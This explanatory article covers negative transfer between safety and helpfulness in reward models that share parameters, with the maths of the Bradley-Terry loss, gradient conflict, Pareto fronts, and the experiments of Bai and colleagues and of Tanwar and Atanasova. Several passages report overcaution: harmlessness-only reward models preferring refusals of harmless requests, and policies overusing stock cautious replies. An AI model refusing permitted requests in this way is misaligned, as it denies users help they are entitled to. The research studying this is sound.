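# Negative Transfer Between Safety and Helpfulness in Reward Models with Shared Parameters

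## How one reward model learns several preferences

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score, which should be higher for answers that people would prefer. Companies that build chat assistants use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this training stage, a language model called the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the policy learns to write the kind of answer that scores well. The reward model's scores replace human ratings because no company could pay people to read every answer a policy writes during training.

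An assistant's answers should be helpful and harmless. Developers often train one reward model to judge both, so both standards share the same parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Learning one standard can then make the model worse at judging the other, which is called negative transfer. A policy picks up the errors of the reward model that trains it, so it matters whether safety judgments get worse and whether average scores would reveal the problem.

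### From comparisons to scores

Reward models usually learn from preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected such pairs. Paid workers chatted with a language model and saw two candidate answers at each turn. In the helpfulness conversations, they asked for advice or help with a task and picked the more helpful and honest answer. In the red-teaming conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more *harmful* answer, which becomes the rejected answer in training. The workers mostly followed their own idea of what "helpful" and "harmful" mean. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar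 and Atanasova, 2026) reports that developers have since trained more than 501 public reward models on the published dataset, HH-RLHF.

To get from labels to scores, the usual method assumes that the gap between two scores fixes the probability that people prefer one answer to the other. Write x for the prompt, y⁺ for the preferred answer, y⁻ for the rejected one and r for the score. Then

$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

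The formula goes back to work by Bradley and Terry in 1952, and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) still presents it as the common choice. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all pairs:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

If the preferred answer scores 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the gap is 1, the predicted probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the gap is −1, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The misranked pair also has a stronger effect on training, because the size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap is one minus the predicted probability. This is 0.73 for the misranked pair and 0.27 for the correctly ranked one. Once a pair has a gap of 5, the gradient is below 0.01 and the pair has almost no further influence on the network.

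The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding 100 to both would not change it. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The loss does not directly determine how a good refusal of one request should score against a good recipe given in reply to another.

As for the network, developers rarely start from nothing. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a typical construction: take an existing language model, there Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and add a layer that converts its internal representation at the end of the answer into one number. The large network is the backbone and the small added layer is the head. (Some newer reward models write a critique of the answer first and derive a score from that.)

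The finished reward model then trains the policy. In Anthropic's set-up the policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Bai and colleagues subtract a small penalty for drifting away from the original policy:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{original policy}),$$

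where the KL divergence measures how far the two policies' output probabilities differ. They set λ to only 0.001 and suspect that they could have left the penalty out. In practice the score does nearly all the steering, and if the reward model overrates some kind of harmful answer, optimisation can drive the policy towards exactly that kind.

### Ways to share parameters

The simplest way to teach a reward model both helpfulness and safety is to combine the two sets of preference pairs and train one backbone with one head. This produces a mixed reward model, while a single-objective model is trained on helpfulness or safety pairs alone. The combined pairs have no labels showing which standard applies. Bai and colleagues suggest that the network may learn to classify each request first and then score responses by the standard that fits.

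Developers can also put several heads on one backbone, so that the model returns separate helpfulness and safety scores. *Pragma-VL* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of this for a model that handles images and text. In the sequential version, the heads train first and then stay fixed while another small network learns to merge their outputs into one score. In the parallel version, everything trains at once. One part of the loss fits the separate scores, and a Bradley-Terry part fits a weighted combination whose weights depend on the request. Separate heads let a model record that an answer is both helpful and dangerous, but the features underneath are still shared, because in joint training every head adjusts the same backbone.

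A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, can make the sharing tighter still. Training leaves the backbone's weights frozen and adjusts only a small add-on, the product of two thin matrices, as *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) explains. Developers can give each objective its own adapter or have all objectives use one. *UniARM* (2026) compares the two arrangements on a safety task with the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca. An earlier method, GenARM, trains one adapter for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, while UniARM uses a single reward model and adjusts its shared features to the desired preference. Objectives that share one adapter also share its small number of trainable parameters, so one would expect any competition for capacity to appear in this arrangement first.

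The alternative is to use separate reward models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the version OpenAI used for GPT-5. One component rates safety and another rates helpfulness, each from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two scores. A very helpful answer with a severe safety violation gets 0.9 × 0 = 0, while a safe, moderately helpful answer gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) instead uses a safety reward for harmful prompts and a helpfulness reward for harmless ones.

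Two networks that share no trainable parameters can't interfere with each other during training. But developers have to train and run both models, and because the policy still needs a single number, someone has to choose how to combine the scores (scalarization). The trade-off between helpfulness and safety remains, although separating the networks lets people see it and set it.

### When helpfulness and safety labels agree

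When a user asks for help with a bank robbery, one answer might give a workable plan and another might politely refuse. An annotator who asks only whether the answer does what the user wanted will pick the plan, while one who asks about harm will pick the refusal, so their labels conflict.

Suppose a user asks how to kill a frozen process on a computer, and the two candidate answers are the correct command and a polite refusal. The command is more helpful. It is also harmless, since "killing" a process means closing a program, so a careful safety annotator would rate the two answers equally or prefer the command.

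Whether a harmful request sets the two standards against each other depends on the two answers in the pair. If both answers to the bank robbery request are refusals, but one is curt and the other explains the harm and tries to talk the user out of it, both labels plausibly favour the longer one. Bai and colleagues call a model that can give this kind of answer a "hostage negotiator". They think their data made it hard to train one, because red-teaming workers kept choosing the worse answer, so the conversations deteriorated and contained few good replies to harmful requests. Yuan and colleagues apply the same idea when they score helpfulness, giving credit for safe alternatives and well-reasoned refusals as well as for direct help.

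Conflict can also come from how a reward model generalises, even when no label introduces it. A model trained only on red-teaming pairs may learn that refusals win whenever a prompt sounds alarming, and then prefer a refusal even when the request is harmless. Tanwar and Atanasova show an example of this over-refusal. Their harmlessness-only model treated a request about an email as a privacy violation and scored the refusal higher, while their helpfulness-only and mixed models both preferred the informative answer.

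### What counts as negative transfer

Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, define transfer by comparison with training on the target task alone. If adding a second task makes the result on the target task worse, the transfer is negative. *FairBranch* (2023) writes this as a difference in accuracy, which for safety becomes

$$\text{transfer} = \text{safety accuracy of the mixed model} - \text{safety accuracy of the safety-only model},$$

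and a value below zero means negative transfer. For the comparison to be fair, the safety-only model should have the same size, the same backbone and the same safety pairs as the mixed one.

A test for negative transfer should compare models trained on the same safety data, a condition that is easy to miss. In one experiment, Bai and colleagues varied the share of safety data from 0 to 100% while keeping the total at 42,000 comparisons. This is a good way to study mixtures, but the half-and-half model was trained on only half as many safety pairs as the all-safety model, so it might do worse on safety even if the helpfulness data did no damage. Tanwar and Atanasova train their mixed models on a whole dataset and their single-objective models on either its safety part or its helpfulness part. This holds the safety pairs constant and comes much closer to the definition of negative transfer.

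Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness do far worse than chance on harmlessness pairs. This is strong evidence that the labels in the two datasets conflict, but it is not negative transfer in the sense used here, because those models never learned safety and so had no safety performance to lose.

### Four causes that look alike

If a mixed reward model performs worse on safety than people hoped, there are at least four possible causes, and they require different fixes.

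If half the labels on the robbery pair favour the plan and half favour the refusal, one score can't satisfy them all. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at a gap of zero, where it is 0.69 per label, and a larger network can't reduce it further. If 70% of the labels favour the refusal, the best gap is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which is a compromise between the opposing labels. Two heads would remove this conflict in the scores. HH-RLHF mostly avoids the conflict because its helpfulness and safety labels come from different conversations. Pragma-VL's data rate every answer for both helpfulness and harmlessness, so the two ratings can favour different answers in the same pair. Noisy labels can also look like opposed preferences. *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models* (2023) notes that noisy labels can cause negative transfer even between tasks with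 the same inputs, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own workers only about 63% of the time.

A reward model may judge safety poorly because it had too little safety data. Anthropic's first batch had 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons, the next had 52,000 and 2,000, and the last had 22,000 and none. If there are simply too few safety pairs, a model trained only on safety will be weak as well, which shows that helpfulness training did no harm. A lopsided ratio is harder to spot. *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) explains, for a quite different field, that the larger task can dominate the updates and leave the smaller one undertrained. A safety-only model doesn't have this problem, so the joint model's shortfall counts as negative transfer, though better weighting or sampling might fix it.

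In *interference during joint learning*, the labels are consistent, the data are sufficient and the network could in principle represent both standards, but training fails to find a solution that does. The usually suspected cause is gradient conflict, in which a small step that lowers one objective's loss raises the other's. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (2020) cites earlier work that links such conflicts to negative transfer. It also reports that in models trained on many languages at once, the languages with the most data are especially likely to be harmed, which suggests that scarce data doesn't explain every case.

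Tasks can interfere with each other because the shared part of the model lacks capacity. Wu and colleagues show this for linear regression, where each task needs one shared dimension. Every task can have its own best solution without interference unless there are fewer dimensions than tasks, in which case the tasks may have to compromise. Adding parameters should then solve the problem, but sometimes it doesn't. *Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities* (2023) reports that widening the network didn't remove the harm for the pair of tasks with the strongest negative transfer. That study used networks for graph data rather than reward models, so it shows only that lack of capacity can't be assumed to be the cause.

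These causes can occur together, and a gap between a mixed and a safety-only model does not show which are present. A better method of combining gradients won't resolve contradictory labels, and a larger backbone won't add missing safety pairs.

### How a loss of safety could stay hidden

Safety benchmarks often contain both harmful requests, where the reward model should score the refusal higher, and alarming but harmless ones, where it should score the answer higher. XSTest, a test suite for exaggerated caution, is one example. Tanwar and Atanasova report the following accuracies, averaged over small reward models from two families. The last column is the unweighted average of the other two.

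| Training data | Should refuse | Should respond | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51.4% |
| Both | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75.0% |

Mixed training raised average accuracy by 23 points. But on requests that call for a refusal, the mixed models got about 14 pairs in 100 wrong, compared with about one for the harmlessness-only models. A developer who saw only the average would miss this loss of nearly 13 points.

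Combining the two preferences can also hurt helpfulness more than safety. In the same results, the mixed models scored more than 27 points below the helpfulness-only models on the harmless requests, about twice the loss in safety on this test. The largest of these models has 1.7 billion parameters, though, and Bai and colleagues, who tested models with up to 52 billion, found that larger reward models are better at applying both standards at once.

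## What theory predicts when objectives share parameters

Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that mixed reward models often underperform single-objective ones. Basic calculus shows one way this can start: a training step can lower the combined loss while raising the safety loss. Whether many such steps produce a worse model is harder to predict, because it depends on the size of the shared network, how the developer weights the two losses and whether the prompt reveals which standard applies. Most of the theory comes from research on multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks at once, and few of the experiments in that research involve reward models.

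### What one step does to each loss

A mixed reward model has a helpfulness loss L_H and a safety loss L_S, which both depend on the same parameters θ. Training minimises L_H + wL_S, where w is the weight on safety. If a developer simply pools the preference pairs, w is the number of safety pairs divided by the number of helpfulness pairs, or about 0.04 for Anthropic's second batch of comparisons.

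Each loss has a gradient, g_H or g_S, which points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. Gradient descent with step size η moves against the weighted sum of the two:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,(g_H + w\,g_S).$$

For a small step, the change in a loss is roughly the inner product of its gradient with the move. This gives

$$\Delta L_S \approx -\eta\,\big(g_H\cdot g_S + w\,\|g_S\|^2\big), \qquad \Delta L_H \approx -\eta\,\big(\|g_H\|^2 + w\,g_H\cdot g_S\big).$$

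In the safety formula, the term with w is the progress due to the safety pairs themselves, and the inner product is the effect of the helpfulness pairs. When the inner product is positive, helpfulness training speeds up the learning of safety. When it is slightly negative, the safety loss still falls, only more slowly than the safety pairs alone would have lowered it. The safety loss rises when

$$g_H\cdot g_S < -\,w\,\|g_S\|^2.$$

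So gradient conflict is necessary but not sufficient for harm at this step. If the weighted safety gradient is at least as long as the helpfulness gradient, a small step can't raise the safety loss, whatever the angle between the two gradients.

Take g_H = (4, 0), g_S = (−1, 1) and w = 1. The inner product is −4 and the squared length of g_S is 2, so the safety loss changes by −η(−4 + 2), a rise of 2η. The helpfulness loss falls by 12η and the total by 10η. Other weights give other results from the same two gradients:

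| Safety weight w | Helpfulness loss | Safety loss | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | −15.8η | +3.9η | −15.7η |
| 1 | −12η | +2η | −10η |
| 3 | −4η | −2η | −10η |
| 5 | +4η | −6η | −26η |

Any weight between 2 and 4 lowers both losses here. In general, some weight lowers both unless one gradient is zero or the two point in exactly opposite directions. The gradients change at every step, though, so a fixed weight that lowers both losses at one step may not do so at the next.

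The Bradley-Terry loss makes well-learned safety pairs easier to erode, because a pair's gradient shrinks with 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Suppose a helpfulness pair has p = 0.6, a safety pair has p = 0.98, and w = 1. Suppose also that the gradients of their score gaps have equal length and a cosine of −0.1 between them. The helpfulness pair then lowers the safety pair's score gap at a rate proportional to 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, while the safety pair's own gradient raises it at a rate proportional to only 0.02, so the safety loss rises. The safety pair's gradient grows as its p falls, and with everything else held fixed, the loss stops rising at p = 0.96, where the model still ranks the pair correctly. A higher loss therefore needn't mean lower accuracy, which falls only when a score gap changes sign.

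### How an average can rise while safety falls

A developer who watched only the total loss in the example with w = 1 would have seen steady progress. Average accuracy can mislead in the same way. Suppose 90% of a test set measures helpfulness and 10% measures safety, and a new training run raises helpfulness accuracy from 70% to 72% but lowers safety accuracy from 75% to 60%. Average accuracy rises from 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 75 = 70.5 to 0.9 × 72 + 0.1 × 60 = 70.8, because with this mix a one-point gain in helpfulness accuracy offsets a nine-point loss in safety accuracy. On a test set split evenly between the two, the average would have fallen from 72.5 to 66.

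Wu and colleagues trained one text classification network on six tasks, most of them about sentiment or opinion, and compared it with six separate networks. Average accuracy rose from 82.6% to 85.1%, but accuracy on one task, sorting questions by type, fell from 85.7% to 78.7%.

### How much room two objectives need

Some losses of this kind may be unavoidable for a given network, and this is usually described in terms of Pareto optimality. *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning* (2025) defines a model as Pareto optimal within a class of models if no other model in the class does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The Pareto front is the set of results that such models achieve. It depends on the class, so a larger network can have a better front.

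An observed trade-off may lie well short of the Pareto front. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that safety and helpfulness fell along one downward line across training configurations (R² = 0.77) in an experiment on policies, specifically language models that use tools. Training on both objectives produced another point on that line and missed better models that were possible. A simple strategy of gathering information and then offering the user clear options without acting usually scored perfectly on safety and highly on helpfulness.

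In the linear theory of Wu and colleagues, objectives need not trade off as long as the shared layer has a dimension for each task. Each task's best solution is a single vector, so the layer can hold all of them and each head can pick out its own. Safety and helpfulness would then need only two of the thousands of dimensions in a modern reward model's backbone, provided that one direction can represent each objective. That isn't guaranteed for safety, which covers privacy, violence, self-harm and much else.

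A very wide shared layer also stops tasks from helping each other, because they no longer need to share. This matters most for a task with little data, which may overfit on its own. In the six-task experiment, the best shared layer had 100 dimensions, while the best separate networks had 1,205 in total.

Wu and colleagues also show that interference can occur between tasks with almost the same solution. In a simulation with one shared dimension, the target and source solutions had a cosine of about 0.96. Adding the source task helped when both tasks' inputs varied along the same directions. When the source inputs varied mainly along other directions, adding the task hurt performance until it had many more examples. Helpfulness prompts and red-teaming prompts differ considerably in content, so a mixed reward model might show the same interference even if annotators applied perfectly compatible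 standards. The simulation used linear regression, so it does not show how large the effect would be in a language model.

Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, replaces the count of dimensions with a count of information. Let Z be the shared features, and let C be an upper limit on how much information they carry about the input. Then for tasks with labels Y₁, …, Y_T,

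$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(Z;Y_t) \;\le\; C + TC(Y_1,\dots,Y_T).$$

The mutual information I(Z; Y_t) is how much knowing the features Z reduces uncertainty about the label Y_t. The total correlation, TC, is the sum of the labels' separate entropies minus their joint entropy, and it measures how much information the labels share. Suppose helpfulness and safety each have an evenly split yes-or-no label, which contains one bit, and the features can carry only one bit in total. If the labels are independent, TC is zero and the two tasks must divide that bit between them. If the labels always agree, TC is one bit and the same feature serves both tasks fully. Keeping b bits for each of T independent tasks requires a capacity of C ≥ Tb, so adding such tasks without adding capacity must eventually hurt some of them.

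Labels that always disagree also have a total correlation of one bit. This disagreement is the worst possible case for a single score, but it is harmless with two heads, because one feature predicts both labels and one head flips the sign. Khan proves that in a linear model with Gaussian data, the cosine between two tasks' suitably rescaled gradients at the start of training has the same sign as the correlation between their labels. If the tasks also have equal noise and signal strength, a cosine further from zero in either direction means a stronger correlation. A strongly negative cosine can therefore indicate that two objectives could share features well if each has its own head.

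The bound limits what any training method could achieve, but training may not reach it. It seems unlikely to constrain two objectives on a full-size backbone, whose features can carry far more than a few bits, and matters more for narrow shared components. Bai and colleagues found that larger reward models are more robust to different data mixtures. Greater capacity could explain this, but larger models also differ from smaller ones in other ways.

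### Which compromises a weighted sum can reach

When a network can't fully satisfy both objectives, the developer has to pick a point on the Pareto front, usually by changing the weight w or the data mixture. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) restates the classical guarantee that if the losses are convex functions of the parameters, every point on the front can be reached by some choice of weights. Neural network losses aren't convex, and *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) repeats the standard caveat that in this case a weighted sum finds only solutions on the convex parts of the front.

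An example from *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) shows what goes wrong. Reduced to one parameter x, its two losses are

$$f_1 = 1 - e^{-(x-1)^2}, \qquad f_2 = 1 - e^{-(x+1)^2}.$$

At x = 0 both losses are 0.63, and no other x lowers both. At x = 1 the first loss is 0 and the second is 0.98, and at x = −1 the values swap. With equal weights, the average loss is 0.63 in the middle and 0.49 at either end. Unequal weights don't help, because they lower the average further at one end and leave it at 0.63 in the middle. In 100 runs with different weights, minimizing the weighted sum found only extreme solutions. If a reward model had a Pareto front of this shape, slowly raising the share of safety data might make the model jump from neglecting safety to neglecting helpfulness, without reaching a balanced compromise.

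Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) prove in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that such a front can arise in linear networks simply because there are fewer shared dimensions than tasks. With as many shared dimensions as tasks, the front shrinks to one point, which is optimal for any positive task weights. In a narrower network, each task's performance depends on how much of its ideal prediction lies within the shared dimensions. Suppose two equally large, uncorrelated tasks share one dimension. If the network captures a share v of the first task, it can capture only 1 − v of the second. When the tasks have equal weights, every value of v is equally good. Otherwise, the optimal network captures only the task with the larger weight.

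With three or more tasks, a weighted sum of the task losses may be unable to reach the balanced solutions. Hu and colleagues show that, for a one-dimensional shared layer, a weighted sum covers the whole Pareto front only if the tasks' ideal predictions can all be made non-negatively correlated by flipping the signs of some of them. The chance that randomly drawn tasks meet this condition falls very quickly as tasks are added. In an experiment on predicting the forces in a robot arm, they picked three tasks that fail the condition and trained 100,000 linear models, each with random weights on the tasks. The solutions clustered where the model did well on one or two tasks, while two specialised algorithms found balanced solutions.

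Two tasks always satisfy the condition, because flipping one sign turns a negative correlation positive. This particular failure therefore doesn't apply if helpfulness and safety are just two objectives, but it can apply if safety is several objectives. The one-parameter example above shows that two objectives can still fail in a non-linear model. The theorem also assumes that all tasks share the same inputs, but helpfulness and red-teaming data have different inputs.

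It therefore helps to know whether a different weight would have prevented the harm. In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) call negative transfer weak if it occurs at the chosen weight and strong if it occurs at every positive weight. They found both among image-recognition tasks. A reward model needs a better mixture of the two objectives if it has only the weak kind, and a different design or different data if it has the strong kind.

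### When the prompt reveals the standard

The capacity results above assume that each task has its own head. A mixed reward model has only one head, but it can still satisfy both objectives if, as Bai and colleagues suggest, it learns to tell from the prompt which standard applies. It then applies only one standard to each prompt. A version of Khan's bound covers this case by counting capacity and label overlap separately for each context.

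Hu and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with ordinary non-linear units can fit every training label of every task if it is wide enough. Their proof gives each task its own block of neurons, which avoids interference because the tasks don't really share parameters. A similar argument works for one head as long as the labels for each prompt are consistent with a single ranking. However, fitting the training pairs guarantees nothing about new prompts, including harmless ones that sound dangerous.

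Extra capacity won't help if the prompt doesn't reveal which standard the annotator applied. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call anything that influenced a label but is missing from the model's input "hidden context". When a developer pools helpfulness and safety pairs, the annotator's instructions become hidden context. Siththaranjan et al. prove that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, given unlimited data and an unrestricted choice of function, ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders them by their average probability of beating the alternatives.

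Borda count ignores how much is at stake. Suppose annotators judge three answers to a robbery request, with 60% of labels following helpfulness and 40% following safety, and suppose we could put values on the answers:

| Answer | Helpfulness value | Safety value | Weighted average value | Average chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan | 2 | −100 | −38.8 | 60% |
| Vague hints | 1 | −10 | −3.4 | 50% |
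| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |

The refusal has the highest average value, but the reward model ranks the full plan first. A comparison records only which answer won, so the plan loses no more votes for a disastrous safety value than it would for a slightly bad one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many it has. The reward model's ranking matches the ranking by average value if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. Conflicts between safety and helpfulness are unlikely to meet that condition, because they concentrate on dangerous requests.

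It is unclear how far this applies to HH-RLHF, because its red-teaming conversations usually look different from its helpfulness conversations. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that return a range of possible scores, and measured how much of the variation the visible text explained. In one version, the share was 0.89 for helpfulness data, 0.77 for harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. Either the text often doesn't show which standard applied, or the model didn't learn to use the clues in it.

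### From one step to a finished model

The formula for a single step holds only for small steps, because a longer step overshoots on a curved loss surface. In the example with w = 1, the first-order formula predicts that a step size of 0.1 lowers helpfulness loss by 1.2 and raises safety loss by 0.2. If both losses curve upwards equally in all directions with second derivative 10, curvature adds 0.5 to each. Helpfulness loss then falls by only 0.7 and safety loss rises by 0.7, so the total doesn't improve. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes the best-known method for removing conflict by projection, yet it argues that conflict alone is not detrimental. In its account, conflicting gradients do serious damage when curvature is high and one gradient is much longer than the other.

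Developers also rarely use plain gradient descent. The popular optimiser Adam rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient. In the example, the joint gradient is (3, 1). Rescaling both components to size one gives a step along (1, 1), which leaves the safety loss unchanged to first order. In *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) show that Adam is partly insensitive to the scale of the losses. They also find no evidence that conflict in gradient direction is specific to multi-task training, and identify differences in gradient length as the main distinguishing factor.

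Data from robot control support this. *MorphAct* (2026) compares gradients from different batches of data at a fixed point in training, in the part of the network that produces the robot's actions. Gradients conflicted 48% of the time when the batches came from different tasks, and 43% of the time when they came from the *same* task. The largest rise in one task's loss after a step on another was 0.80%. Much of the apparent conflict between objectives may therefore be noise from small batches, so a fair measurement needs to compare batches within each objective as well as between objectives.

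*Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (2021) directly tests how one task affects another by applying the first task's update to the shared parameters, comparing the second task's loss before and after, and averaging over many steps. *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning* (2026) estimates the same effect from gradients and reports that it varies so much from step to step that a single reading is unreliable, which is why averaging over training helps.

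Even gradient conflict that persists to the end of training doesn't show that training went wrong. When joint training settles at a minimum, g_H + wg_S = 0, so the two gradients are either both zero or exactly opposed. They are opposed at any compromise between the objectives, whether or not a better one exists elsewhere. Harm can also appear without much conflict. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) studied policies rather than reward models and saw some objectives decline although their gradients didn't strongly conflict. They attribute the decline to how each reward varies with the combined score.

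Several experiments have found only a weak link between gradient conflict and final performance. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) tracked the percentage of conflicting gradient pairs through training and found that it did not correlate well with performance. Jiang and colleagues found that negative transfer in image recognition was sometimes worse when gradients agreed closely. They suggest that a conflicting task can act as regularisation, reducing overfitting by slowing the fit to the training data.

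Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, separated how training tasks together affects optimisation from how it affects test accuracy. In one experiment, they split a set of clothing images into two tasks and made a third by shuffling the labels of the second. Test accuracy on the first task rose when it was trained with the second and fell when it was trained with the shuffled version. When they compared models at equal training loss, both effects were already visible at more than 1,000 times the final loss, so the drop in accuracy didn't come from a failure to finish optimising. Across their image and text experiments, more conflict between tasks was associated with poorer optimisation but had little or no correlation with test accuracy.

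## Experiments that train on one objective and on both

There are theoretical reasons to think joint training might damage safety judgments and others to think it might not, so only experiments can settle the question. The ideal experiment compares a model trained only on safety with one trained on both objectives, using the same backbone and the same safety pairs for both. The closest study used backbones of at most 1.7 billion parameters. The experiments on larger models differ from the ideal in ways that affect what one can conclude from them.

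### Anthropic's mixtures

Bai and colleagues ran the first experiment of this kind in 2022. They had 42,000 red-teaming comparisons, so they made every training set that size and varied the mix from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%. They trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on these mixtures and measured their accuracy on held-out helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

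Models trained on only one objective did significantly worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing about harmlessness would get about half of the harmlessness pairs right. To score well below half, it must have learned a rule that is systematically wrong for those pairs, such as preferring whichever answer does more of what the user asked. Models trained only on red-teaming data likewise tended to prefer the worse answer to ordinary requests.

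Training on a mixture of both objectives repaired much of this, more easily in large models. In those models, mean accuracy over the two objectives rose steeply once the mixture contained some data of each kind, then stayed nearly flat. In small models, it rose more gradually and had a distinct peak in the middle. The choice of ratio therefore mattered much more for a 13-million-parameter model than for a 52-billion-parameter one, which lost little accuracy even when the ratio was quite wrong.

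A falling safety accuracy curve is a poor measure of negative transfer here, because every added helpfulness pair replaced a safety pair and the loss of safety data could also explain the fall. A flat curve is easier to interpret. If safety accuracy barely changes when helpfulness pairs replace many of the safety pairs, then neither the lost safety data nor the added helpfulness data did much damage, unless the helpfulness data improved safety enough to offset the loss.

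In a second experiment, Bai and colleagues kept the data fixed and varied w, the weight on harmlessness in the loss L_H + wL_S, trying 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10. Raising w from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% in the 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter one. Both figures compare one mixed model with another, so they measure sensitivity to w rather than the gap between a mixed and a single-objective model.

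Giving helpfulness more weight may not affect safety in the way that giving safety more weight affects helpfulness, because the two objectives differ in difficulty. Bai and colleagues found that many of the policies they trained overused stock cautious replies. They suggested that this happened because a policy can score well on red-teaming prompts just by recognising a harmful request and declining, while helpfulness takes more sophistication. Refusals may also be easy for a reward model to learn, but that leaves open how easily other training would displace them.

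The same paper includes a useful control, in which Bai and colleagues trained reward models on their helpfulness and harmlessness data, on comparisons of article summaries, and on everything together. Large models trained on everything did as well on each kind of data as the specialised ones. Sharing a backbone therefore didn't reduce performance by itself, at least when the added skill didn't contradict the others. Bai and colleagues describe the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness as "relatively unique".

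Bai and colleagues conjecture that size helps because larger models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones, and so at choosing which standard to apply. Another of their experiments is consistent with this. Without using any red-teaming examples, they measured how far each prompt's internal activations lay from those of typical helpfulness prompts. This distance separated the two kinds of prompt better in larger models. In the middle layers of the 52-billion-parameter model, a random red-teaming prompt lay further out than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time. The information needed to choose the right standard is therefore easier to extract from larger models, but the experiment did not show that the reward models use it.

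### Fifty-four small reward models

Tanwar and Atanasova came much closer to the ideal experiment in June 2026. They started from six pretrained backbones: GPT-2 small, medium and large, and SmolLM2 with 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. From each backbone they trained a helpfulness-only, a harmlessness-only and a mixed reward model, with three random seeds each, for a total of 54 models. They updated all the parameters instead of using adapters because they wanted to inspect the networks' neurons afterwards.

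Tanwar and Atanasova trained the mixed models on HH-RLHF, which has about 161,000 pairs. Bai and colleagues count 42,000 red-teaming comparisons, so roughly 26% of the pairs are about safety. Tanwar and Atanasova simply pooled the pairs, which gives safety a weight w of about 0.35 relative to helpfulness. Each model trained for two epochs, so a mixed model trained on every safety pair about as often as the corresponding harmlessness-only model did.

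The researchers tested on 25 tasks from three public reward model benchmarks (RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench), and classed 17 as helpfulness tasks and eight as safety tasks. The table gives percentage accuracy on the safety tasks, averaged over backbones and seeds.

| Safety task | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests, should refuse | 0.22 | 95.78 | 41.56 |
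| Do Not Answer, should refuse | 11.15 | 88.73 | 31.17 |
| Offensive requests, should refuse | 18.67 | 99.00 | 87.00 |
| XSTest, should refuse | 11.51 | 98.67 | 86.08 |
| RM-Bench, should refuse | 8.31 | 97.39 | 83.96 |
| RewardBench 2 safety, best of several answers | 11.09 | 69.68 | 33.41 |
| RM-Bench, should respond | 91.72 | 11.56 | 57.84 |
| XSTest, should respond | 91.36 | 5.76 | 63.91 |

Adding helpfulness data lowered accuracy by 54 points on dangerous requests and by 58 on Do Not Answer, a collection of questions that a chatbot should decline. On both tasks, the mixed models gave the higher score to the answer that complied more than half the time. Accuracy on XSTest's harmful requests fell by less than 13 points. The first two test sets are small, with 100 and 136 requests, but sampling noise can't produce gaps of more than 50 points.

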